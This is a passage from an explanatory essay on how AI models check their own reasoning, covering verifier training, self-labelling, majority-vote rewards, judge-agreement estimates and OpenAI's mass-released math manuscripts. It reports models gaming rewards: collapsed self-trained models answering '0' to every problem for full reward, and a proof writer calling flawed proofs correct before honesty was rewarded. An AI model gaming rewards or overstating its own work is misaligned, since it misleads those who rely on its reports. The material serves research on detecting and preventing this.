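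Chen and colleagues think that the models learned to notice when a solution was going wrong. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the beginnings of solutions to 1,545 problems, and asked models to continue from there. The model that had practised judging recovered from the mistakes more often than the one that had practised answering. But part of the gain may have a simpler explanation. One way to judge an answer is to solve the problem again and compare, so the model that practised judging may also have been practising how to solve problems.

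The models also became better at judging solutions by a different model. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 62.3%, and the largest model's from 64.5% to 69.5%. Practice in answering hardly improved the smallest model's judging, but it raised the largest model's accuracy to 68.8%, so separate practice in judging may matter less as models grow. Chen and colleagues tested no model with more than 7 billion weights, and they acknowledge that their results may not extend beyond mathematics.

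This training also rewards verdicts on final answers only, so a model would earn a reward for approving the schoolchild's 16/64.

### Proofs graded by experts

An answer key is not enough to grade a proof, because someone has to check the steps. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore started with human judgement. They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error.

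The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the experts' score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts' score. For example, it earned 0.5 for giving a 1 to a proof that the experts had scored 0.5.

With this reward, a verifier could earn full marks for scoring a bad proof 0 while listing faults that did not exist. Experts therefore also graded some of the verifier's reports, and the researchers trained a second verifier, the *meta-verifier*, to predict those grades. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. The researchers multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that inventing a fault lowered the reward even when the score was right.

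The meta-verifier's average grade for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. But the verifier was rewarded during training for getting high grades from the meta-verifier, so experts might have seen a smaller improvement. It is reasonable not to add another checker for the meta-verifier, because experts graded its training examples and because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one.

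The next task was to train a model that writes proofs. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They changed this by making the reward depend partly on honesty. The verifier's score for the proof counted for 76% of the reward, and the model's self-evaluation counted for 24%. The self-evaluation earned more the closer its score was to the verifier's, and the researchers again multiplied the result by a grade for whether the reported faults were real. If that grade is always 1, the rewards are:

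| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model always gets a higher reward for reporting a failure than for hiding it. A correct proof gets a far higher reward than an honest report of a bad one, so the model has no incentive to write bad proofs and report them.

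As the proofs improved, their faults became subtler and experts needed more time to find them, so Shao and colleagues automated the scoring. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults it reported. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no reported fault held up, it received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely, and the researchers report that its scores agreed well with expert judgement. The procedure protects against invented faults, but if the verifier cannot recognise some kind of bad step, every check may miss it, and the proof will enter the training data with a perfect score.

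The finished model was a single network that both wrote proofs and checked them. For each problem, it wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones using the faults it had found. It repeated the checking and revision until a proof passed all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. Experts then marked the best proof. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

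These marks are good evidence that the checking works, because they came from people rather than the verifier. According to Shao and colleagues, the proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and when the model had not fully solved a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proof. However, the model fully solved all but four of the 24 competition problems, so these competitions provide little evidence of how reliably it recognises its own failures. Mathematicians also largely agree on what counts as a valid proof, whereas experts grading everyday material inferences would agree less often.

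### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces *Internal Coherence Maximization*, a method for training a model without an answer key or graders. The model labels a collection of claims as true or false, including the claim that San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rainfall than Boston. The method looks for the set of labels that fits together best according to the model, and then trains the model on those labels.

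The score for a set of labels is *αP* − *I*, where *P* is the labels' *mutual predictability*, *I* is the number of contradictions among them, and *α* sets the balance between the two. To calculate *P*, the method hides each label in turn, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. *P* is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct, lower the score.

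Suppose there are four claims, and the model can predict each label from the others with a probability of 0.9. *P* is then 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.42. If the labels are jumbled and each probability is only 0.6, *P* is about −2.04. Wen and colleagues started with *α* at 50, which makes the scores −21 and −102 before any penalty for contradictions. A contradiction subtracts only a point or two, so predictability dominates the score, and the method needs a separate step to remove contradictions.

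Nobody could try every combination of labels for thousands of claims, so the method searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labelled, and chooses the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keeps the pair with the best score. A new label can therefore overturn an old one.
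4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it may still accept the change, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

The last step helps the search escape from a poor set of labels that no single change would improve. At the start, the method accepts a change that lowers the score by 2 about 82% of the time. After several thousand steps, it does so only about 14% of the time.

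The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.1 models that had learned to predict text but had no further training as assistants. The table compares the accuracy of models trained on their own labels with that of models trained on outside labels, and with contrast-consistent search, the probing method of Burns and colleagues:

| Task | Own labels | Outside labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
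| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not tested |

The outside labels were correct answers, except in the third task, where they were the judgements of individual human annotators. On the blog posts, people were right only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues write that they were at first very sceptical of their results. They repeated the experiment on a copy of the data without the correct labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code.

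They also used the method to train a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and a network trained on those labels supplied the rewards for training an assistant. On average, this assistant scored as well as one whose rewards came from high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. A reward network based on Claude Opus 4 assigned these scores, so the comparison also relies on a model's verdicts.

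### Coherent labels and the model's own concepts

Mutual predictability favours any concept that the model already has and applies consistently. Wen and colleagues tested the limits of this by inventing a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun. They used the method to decide which of two poems was better, without specifying this preference, and it did no better than guessing at the reader's choice. The method can only bring out a concept that is prominent in the model, and mentioning the sun is not a prominent part of the model's concept of a better poem.

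The same limit applies to bad inferences. If everything a model has learned about surgeons reflects the assumption that they are men, labels that agree with that assumption will predict one another very well.

Some tasks need the rule against contradictions. When the researchers removed it from the task of comparing replies, the search nearly always gave every claim the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless. The rule prevents this because "reply A is better than reply B" and "reply B is better than reply A" cannot both be labeled true. On the questions about misconceptions, this failure was rare even without the rule.

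In another test, the researchers added random errors to correct labels until the labels were only as accurate as the model's own. Models that learned from these labels did worse. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, ran a similar test on the views of particular groups, such as people from one country or supporters of one political party. Feng had also worked on the original method. In this test, the model inferred a group's answers to some questions, then used them as examples in its instructions when answering new ones, so its weights did not change.

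With Llama-3.1-70B, the inferred examples worked about as well as real survey answers. On a survey of many countries, the model predicted 71.7% of a group's other answers with the inferred examples and 71.2% with the real ones. On a survey of American political opinion, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Mahbub and colleagues then altered the inferred examples at random to make them less coherent but equally accurate, and scores on both surveys fell by about eight points.

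The researchers conclude that the coherence of the examples matters more than their accuracy, plausibly because random errors obscure what the examples have in common, while consistent errors do not. But a model could then also learn a mistaken concept very efficiently from coherent examples. The differences in results between groups fit this worry. The inferred examples brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and made predictions for Brazil worse. A smaller model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with the inferred examples than with no examples on three of the four collections of questions. Adding real answers from people helped most when the researchers chose the questions on which the model's inferred labels were least predictable, so the method may help decide where to ask for outside evidence.

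### Rewards for agreeing with the majority

A simpler way to train without labels is to treat a model's most common answer as correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times. Every attempt that gave the most common answer earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0. After each round of training, the updated model answered new problems, and its answers were scored the same way.

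Training on its own verdicts at first roughly doubled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on competition problems that it had not trained on. With two of the three training collections, its best score matched that of a model trained with an answer key. With the third and hardest collection, DAPO, its best score was about 75% of the answer-key model's. Its accuracy on DAPO peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed with one of the easier collections when training went on for longer.

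During the collapse, the reward the model gave itself suddenly rose. The researchers read its outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

An example with three problems shows why the reward allows this. Suppose that a model gives the right answer to the first problem 40% of the time and three different wrong answers 20% of the time each. It gets the second problem right 70% of the time. On the third, it gives one particular wrong answer 70% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. With enough votes, the majority is right about the first two problems and wrong about the third:

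| Model's behaviour | Average accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47% | 0.60 |
| Always gives its most common answer to each problem | 67% | 1.00 |
| Answers "0" to every problem | 0% | 1.00 |

Training first moves the model from the top row towards the middle one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. The model loses its occasional correct answers to the third problem, but it gains more on the first two. But the reward is the same in the middle and bottom rows, so it doesn't keep the model from moving on to the bottom one. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that when problems are hard, learning to repeat one answer is easier than learning to solve them.

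Some collapsed models still reason well. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a smaller Qwen model trained on science questions with majority rewards. One question asks how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration, and the model correctly calculates 68.4 grams. The other asks for the top speed of a wheel, and the model derives the right formula. But training had taught the model to discard the conclusions of good inferences, so it gives 0 as its final answer to both. It earns the full reward because all its other attempts also end in 0.

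Other researchers have seen the same decline. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that majority rewards made performance fall sharply in three Qwen models, while training that also used rephrased questions stayed stable.

### Preventing the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. One was early stopping. They set aside 1% of the DAPO problems with their correct answers, tested the model on them during training, and kept the version that scored highest. This worked well, but it requires correct answers for those problems.

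Another fix is to let the original model vote once and keep its answers as fixed labels. The trained model then no longer earns a reward for answering "0" to everything, because changing its own answers does not change the labels. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. The original model's mistakes remain in the labels, but training cannot make them worse.

The researchers also trained a model on only the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify without an answer key by choosing those on which the model's votes agreed most. The model kept improving through three passes and did about as well as one trained on all the problems with the answer key. Training on easy problems delays the collapse but doesn't change the reward, so the model might still collapse with longer training.

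In one case, the model did not collapse even without a remedy. The researchers trained it on the 30 problems of a single competition, and it settled on a single answer for nearly every problem while its accuracy stayed up. They suspect that its votes soon all agreed because there were so few problems. Once every attempt at a problem earns the same reward, the rewards no longer cause the algorithm to change the weights.

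It is also unclear how much of the early improvement came from the votes. Wen and colleagues point out that Qwen models can improve on standard tests even when the rewards are random, which they attribute to test questions that leaked into the models' training data. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the question of when training without labels works is still unsettled.

### Training against a gambler

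A reward for coherent probabilities might seem safer than a reward for identical answers, because it accounts for how statements are related. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tested this by training models against a simulated gambler who looks for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee the gambler a profit. The larger the guaranteed profit, the larger the model's penalty. The paper is a single-author preprint that no outside expert has reviewed.

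The gambler profits when the model's probabilities for a statement and its negation do not add up to 1, or when its probabilities for two wordings of the same statement differ. If the model gives a statement a probability of 0.8 in one wording and 0.2 in another, the gambler's guaranteed profit is half the difference, or 0.3.

Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training on text can produce such differences between wordings even if it works perfectly. Suppose half of all authors affirm a statement and half deny it, and those who affirm it write 80% of the formal texts and 20% of the informal ones. A perfect predictor of text will give the statement a probability of 0.8 when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is informal. More text would not remove the difference, because both are correct predictions of what an author would write and the training never compares them.

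Before training anything, Dragonevskiy measured the incoherence of four models. He had decided to end the project if the median profit was below 0.05 for all of them. It was, but he then looked more closely at the same data, found larger profits on negations and between different wordings, and wrote new criteria for a training experiment. He kept those criteria in his own files, so outsiders cannot confirm when he wrote them.

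In the first experiment, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights was trained on both correct answers to factual questions and the gambler's penalty. The gambler's median profit on negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model trained only on the answers. But two of the four runs did no better than chance on questions that required chaining comparisons. In one form of failure, the model gave every statement a probability of 0.5. In the other, its probabilities were extreme and consistent with one another but unrelated to the truth. Neither form gives a gambler a guaranteed profit.

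Dragonevskiy then added a calibration term, a penalty based on the Brier score for statements whose truth is known. He also reduced the weight of the gambler's penalty and began keeping the best version from each run. Eight of ten runs now met his standard for stability. The median profit on negations was 0.0015, and accuracy on new factual questions was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% without the gambler. Four more runs at the original penalty weight also did well, so the lower weight does not explain the improvement, but keeping the best version may have contributed.

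The calibration term supplies the correct answers for some of the statements, so part of the improvement came from outside evidence. In a later comparison, the calibration term without the gambler reduced the median profit on negations from 0.282 to 0.118. It did not reduce the inconsistency between wordings, so reducing that required the gambler.

The right balance between the penalties also depends on the model. When Dragonevskiy used the same settings on a model with 7 billion weights, accuracy on the facts fell to 51% in one of the four runs. This didn't happen in four more runs with changed settings, but he tried only two with a weaker gambler and two with a stronger calibration term.

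## How can self-assessment be checked where nobody knows the right answer?

Dragonevskiy's most stable training runs needed statements whose truth somebody already knew, and most tests of self-checking also need known answers. But a model's verdicts are most useful where nobody knows the answer, as with a new proof. In those cases, nobody can count how many verdicts are right.

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers compare judges with one another, look for contradictions, plant errors, carry results over from questions with known answers, or obtain a small number of reliable checks. Each method measures something other than accuracy, so its result is evidence about accuracy only under a further assumption.

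### What agreement between judges reveals

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, showed that agreement between judges can reveal how often each of them is wrong. Suppose two judges give yes-or-no verdicts on the same inferences, with error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is

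(1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₁*e*₂ = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁*e*₂.

One such equation has two unknowns and cannot be solved. Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three error rates. The algebra is easier with each judge's *margin*, 1 − 2*e*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin toss. Twice the agreement rate, minus 1, equals the product of the two margins:

| Pair of judges | Agreement | Product of their margins |
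|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| First and third | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Second and third | 0.62 | 0.24 |

These products are enough to calculate each judge's error rate without knowing any correct answers. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of the first judge's margin: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The margin is 0.8, so the error rate is 0.1. The second judge's margin is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, which gives an error rate of 0.2, and the third's is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, which gives an error rate of 0.3.

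The equations have a second solution, in which all the margins are negative and the error rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Judges who are nearly always wrong agree with each other as often as judges who are nearly always right, so the method has to assume the judges do better than chance.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Three identical judges always agree, so the method estimates that all three are perfect, even if they are wrong 30% of the time. Partial copying also makes the estimated error rate too low. Suppose three judges are each wrong 30% of the time, share one verdict in half of all cases, and otherwise judge independently. Each pair then agrees 79% of the time, and the method puts their error rate at 12%. If they share a verdict in one case out of five, the estimate is 21%.

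Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, because it sets a minimum for the judges' combined error rates whether or not their errors are independent. If two judges disagree in 26% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 26%.

Platanios and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that the judges' errors are independent. With more judges, one can use the rates at which whole groups agree to find the error rates that fit with the least dependence between errors. On two real datasets, their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. The method still can't detect a mistake that every judge shares, because the judges then agree just as they would if they were all right.

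Language models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one public collection of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues (2025) also reported that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore improve accuracy but make the judges' errors less independent.

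How much this matters depends on how often the judges fail together. In Davidson and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did so more than twice as often as chance predicts. If three yes-or-no judges were each wrong 10% of the time and each pair failed together twice as often as chance predicts, the method would estimate their error rate at 8.8%, close enough for many purposes. At four times chance, the estimate would be 6.4%. Measuring the overlap requires some questions with known answers.

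### NELL

The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a computer program, relied for years on agreement between its parts. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started it in January 2010 and ran it day and night. It began with a list of categories, such as cities and athletes, and relations, such as which athlete plays for which team, with some examples of each. It searched web pages for more examples, used them to learn new ways of recognising such things, and searched again.

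NELL had several components that proposed candidate beliefs from different kinds of evidence. One used the phrases around a name, such as "mayor of", another used lists and tables on web pages, and another used features of the name itself, such as capital letters and word endings. NELL accepted a candidate if one component gave it a high confidence score or if several components proposed it. It rejected candidates that contradicted its existing beliefs, for example by putting something in two mutually exclusive categories.

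A fourth component learned inferential links in the form of rules, such as "if an athlete plays for a team and the team plays in a league, the athlete plays in that league". People reviewed the new rules before NELL used them, and approved about 92%.

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues reported in 2010 that NELL had collected about 242,000 beliefs after 67 days. They checked samples by hand and estimated that 74% were true. Accuracy fell during the run, from 90% for beliefs added in the first third to 71% in the second and 57% in the last. The easy facts probably came first, but NELL also used its false beliefs to infer new ones. The *New York Times* described one case in October 2010. NELL had classed internet cookies as baked goods, and then took sentences about people deleting their cookies as evidence of how people talk about baked goods. Because people also delete computer files, NELL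 soon added those to the category.

The components looked at different evidence, so at first their errors were fairly independent. But they all learned from the same store of accepted beliefs, and once a mistake got in, it became a training example for every component. Their later agreement about files and cookies came from one original error, so it was no longer evidence that they were right.

For about the first six months, the researchers let NELL run without correcting its beliefs, and it did badly on about a quarter of its categories and relations. They then began to spend around five minutes on each category and relation every two weeks, removing the obvious errors. By October the newspaper reported an accuracy of 87% for about 390,000 beliefs. The two accuracy figures may not be strictly comparable, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from these corrections. Still,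 five minutes per category or relation every two weeks is very little outside judgement for a program that read the web continuously.

### Contradictions without an answer key

When a system may be better at a task than the people judging it, they can't grade its answers, but they can still notice when two answers are inconsistent. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for such inconsistencies in chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of positions that were identical for the purposes of the game. GPT-4 forecast that a sporting record would improve and then worsen, although a record can only improve. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to his criminal record.

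Each failure proves that there is an error somewhere, but it doesn't show how bad the system is overall. For example, a strong chess engine can misjudge some positions and still beat every human player.

A pass proves much less, partly because it depends on which questions the tester asked. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding events can raise the profit a gambler can guarantee from a model's probabilities, but can never lower it. They gave GPT-OSS-120B the past returns of two stocks and asked about each stock's next return, then added sixteen questions about the two returns together, such as whether both would fall in the lowest range. The extra questions raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024 on average, more than the entire profit of 0.0021 in their original test with one stock. A model might therefore look coherent only because the tester didn't ask the questions that would reveal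 its inconsistencies.

The wording of the prompt also affects how coherent the answers are. Andrews and Sarkar told the model to count how many past returns fell in each range, use those shares as starting estimates and then apply its judgement. This is a sensible way to forecast, but it made the answers much less coherent. Giving the model the counts made the answers more coherent. Passing a coherence test under one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model would pass under another.

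Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, and they also released a set of questions that will resolve in 2028. Anyone can measure a model's consistency on these questions now and its accuracy once they resolve. If the consistency ranking predicts the accuracy ranking over such a long period, there would be better reason to trust consistency tests on questions that never resolve, although any particular consistent model could still be wrong.

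### Planting errors

A tester who doesn't know which inferences in a collection are wrong can deliberately introduce errors into a few and count how many of those the model flags. The fraction flagged is an estimate of the model's recall, and it doesn't require an answer key for the rest.

Software engineers have long planted errors in programs to estimate how many faults remain. Suppose a tester does the same with a long chain of reasoning, planting 20 errors. A model finds 15 of them, along with 30 natural errors that experts then confirm. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the 30 are three-quarters of the total, so there were 40 and 10 remain. But if the model catches only 30% of natural errors, there were 100 and 70 remain, even though it found the same 15 planted errors.

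Natural errors are likely to be harder to find than inserted ones. Suppose someone changes a plus to a minus in the middle of a correct solution. The later lines still follow from the plus, so a judge can spot the inconsistency without following the argument. When a mathematician makes the same slip naturally, she carries the minus through the rest of the calculation, so the later lines are consistent with it. A model's own errors should be even harder for it to find, because the same weights that produced them will judge them.

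The best contrary evidence comes from code. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) had people insert bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and trained a model to criticise such programs. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred this model's criticisms to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases, so training on planted errors carried over to natural ones, at least to some degree. However, a natural error can be included in a test only after somebody has found it. Tests with planted errors and tests with natural ones therefore both leave out the errors that everyone misses, which are the ones a user most needs to know about.

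Failing a test with planted errors is more informative than passing it. A judge that misses an obvious reversed sign shouldn't be trusted to catch subtler mistakes, while catching every planted error shows only that it can catch errors of those types. Testers can make a pass more informative by planting the kinds of mistakes that models have actually made.

### Carrying accuracy over from questions with answers

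People often test a judge on questions with known answers and assume that it will do about as well on questions whose answers nobody knows. Most trust in experts rests on a similar assumption. For example, a doctor who has been right about many patients earns some trust about the next one.

Inferring how well a language model will judge answers on one task from its record on another is risky, even when the tasks are similar. For example, GPT-4's record of judging plans in Blocksworld would have been a very poor guide to how well it judged them in Mystery Blocksworld.

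Questions with known answers are also not a random sample. Exam problems have answer keys because somebody has solved them, and solved problems appear in the texts that models learn from. By contrast, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a trial of an internal model on ten research-level problems set by experts, where correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, the company considered at least five of the attempts likely to be correct. It had also been confident of another attempt that turned out to be wrong, even though the model and ChatGPT had exchanged messages, partly to verify the proofs.

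A researcher can test, one step at a time, whether a judge's record on easier problems predicts its accuracy on harder ones. She could measure its accuracy on school mathematics, predict its accuracy on competition problems, and then check the prediction against the known answers. If such predictions keep coming true as the problems get harder and less familiar, she has more reason to trust the next one. If one fails, she knows roughly where the judge's record stops predicting its accuracy. A prediction about questions with no known answers will always be a guess, though it can be a well-informed one.

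### Spending a few reliable checks

Often the right answer can be found, but finding it for every inference would take too much work. An expert might have to read a proof, or a laboratory might have to run an experiment. The practical question is then which inferences to check.

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) distinguish *weak verification*, a fast but fallible score such as a model's own confidence, from *strong verification*, a slow check that they treat as always right. The system can accept or reject each answer based on the weak score, or run a strong check.

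Suppose that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as paying for four strong checks, and so is rejecting a right one. Suppose also that the weak score is calibrated, so accepting an answer that scores 0.9 costs 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 on average. The expected costs, in units of one strong check, are:

| Weak score | Accept | Reject | Strong check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | **0.4** | 3.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | **1** |
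| 0.1 | 3.6 | **0.4** | 1 |

The best policy accepts answers scored above 0.75, rejects those below 0.25 and checks the rest. If accepting a wrong answer were as bad as twenty strong checks, the upper threshold would rise to 0.95. Kiyani and colleagues prove that with a calibrated score, some policy with two thresholds is always optimal. The savings depend on how often the score is close to 0 or 1, because if most scores are near 0.5, nearly every answer goes to the expert.

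Without known right answers, nobody can tell whether the score is calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm that doesn't assume it is. The user sets a target, such as accepting at most 15% of wrong answers. Each time a strong check exposes a wrong answer, the algorithm raises the acceptance threshold if that answer scored above it, and otherwise lowers the threshold by a smaller amount. These adjustments balance out when 15% of wrong answers score above the threshold. A second threshold controls how many right answers the system rejects.

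The algorithm also sends some answers to the strong check at random, including those with very high or very low scores. Otherwise, an overconfident judge could give every answer a high score, the system would accept them all, and no strong check would reveal the errors. If the algorithm checks only one in ten of the high-scoring answers, it makes each adjustment from those checks ten times as large to account for the nine it didn't check.

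In one experiment, a model filled in small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak score only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Both, with 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Both, with 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong check at every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With the 1% targets, the system did almost as well as with constant checking while using 46% fewer strong checks. On the hardest mathematics problems tested, the weak scores were less decisive and the reduction was smaller. The system solved 60% of those problems using two strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% using 2.8.

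Kiyani and colleagues prove that the error rates stay near their targets whatever the questions, the model or the quality of the weak score, but the guarantee includes an allowance for chance that can be large. If the algorithm randomly checks one in ten of the clear-cut cases, the largest part of the allowance, at 95% confidence, is 30 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and 3 points after 100,000. In the experiments, the error rates settled close to the 15% target, so the allowance seems much larger than the algorithm needs. Someone who can check only a few hundred cases would have to rely on these experimental results rather than the proof.

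The targets are also averages over all questions. If 900 of 1,000 wrong answers concern arithmetic and 100 concern law, a system could meet a 10% target by catching every error in arithmetic and none in law. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest thresholds that depend on the question. The method also needs a strong check that is reliable whenever it is used, and no such check exists for questions on which experts disagree.

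### 722 mathematics manuscripts

A release by OpenAI in October 2026 raised all of these problems at once. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model attempted about 4,000 problems in an evaluation that produced 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results. Many came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI cautioned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors.

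OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims.

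The withdrawn papers are a small example of correlated errors, because one wrong sign made three results fail. Errors could spread between other papers in the release too. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed. If each of the three arguments independently had a 90% chance of being right, there would be a 73% chance that all three were right.

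About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. We can't infer from these that the remaining 58%, or roughly 216 results, are about as good, because a faulty proof cannot pass Lean as it stands, so the check selects sound proofs. If the other results lack Lean proofs only because OpenAI hasn't got to them yet, they may be nearly as reliable as the first group was before checking. If OpenAI tried to formalise them and failed, they may be much worse. A record of how many errors were found in attempts to formalise the results would help to decide between these possibilities.

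Lean also checks a proof only against the statement written in Lean. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A reader can check some of these matches fairly easily. For example, the formal version of the model's result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, takes nine lines and uses a standard library's definition.

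The gap can be serious in longer proofs. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the Lean code often imposed stronger conditions than the corresponding steps in the paper, so Lean had verified those steps for fewer cases than the paper claimed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the problem is solved, but the paper's argument is still unchecked.

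A Lean proof may also settle a different question from the one people care about. Later in October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit argues that the verified result shows only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes. Woit is a severe critic of the company's publicity, but his objection doesn't depend on an error in the proof.

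For results without a Lean proof, the easiest check is to ask another model. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) says OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". That doesn't show the result is wrong, since a weaker model may reject a proof because it cannot follow it.

The strong check is expert review, which takes a lot of time for these manuscripts. Some are hard to read even for specialists. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean specialist, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, with only one formally verified. It also reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of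 the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Experts will read the most famous results first, which makes sense for mathematics but gives a poorer estimate of the overall error rate than a random sample would. If experts read 30 of the unformalised results, chosen at random, and found fatal errors in three, the best estimate of the error rate would be 10%, with a plausible range from about 2% to 27%. That range is wide, but the method wouldn't require assumptions about independent judges or planted errors.

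Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model did not solve. The model's attempts at those problems would be even more useful for checking its self-assessment. If it usually reported that it had failed, its claim to have succeeded elsewhere would be somewhat credible, but much less so if it often produced a confident proof that somebody else had to reject.

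## Does the verdict a model states reflect what the network computed?

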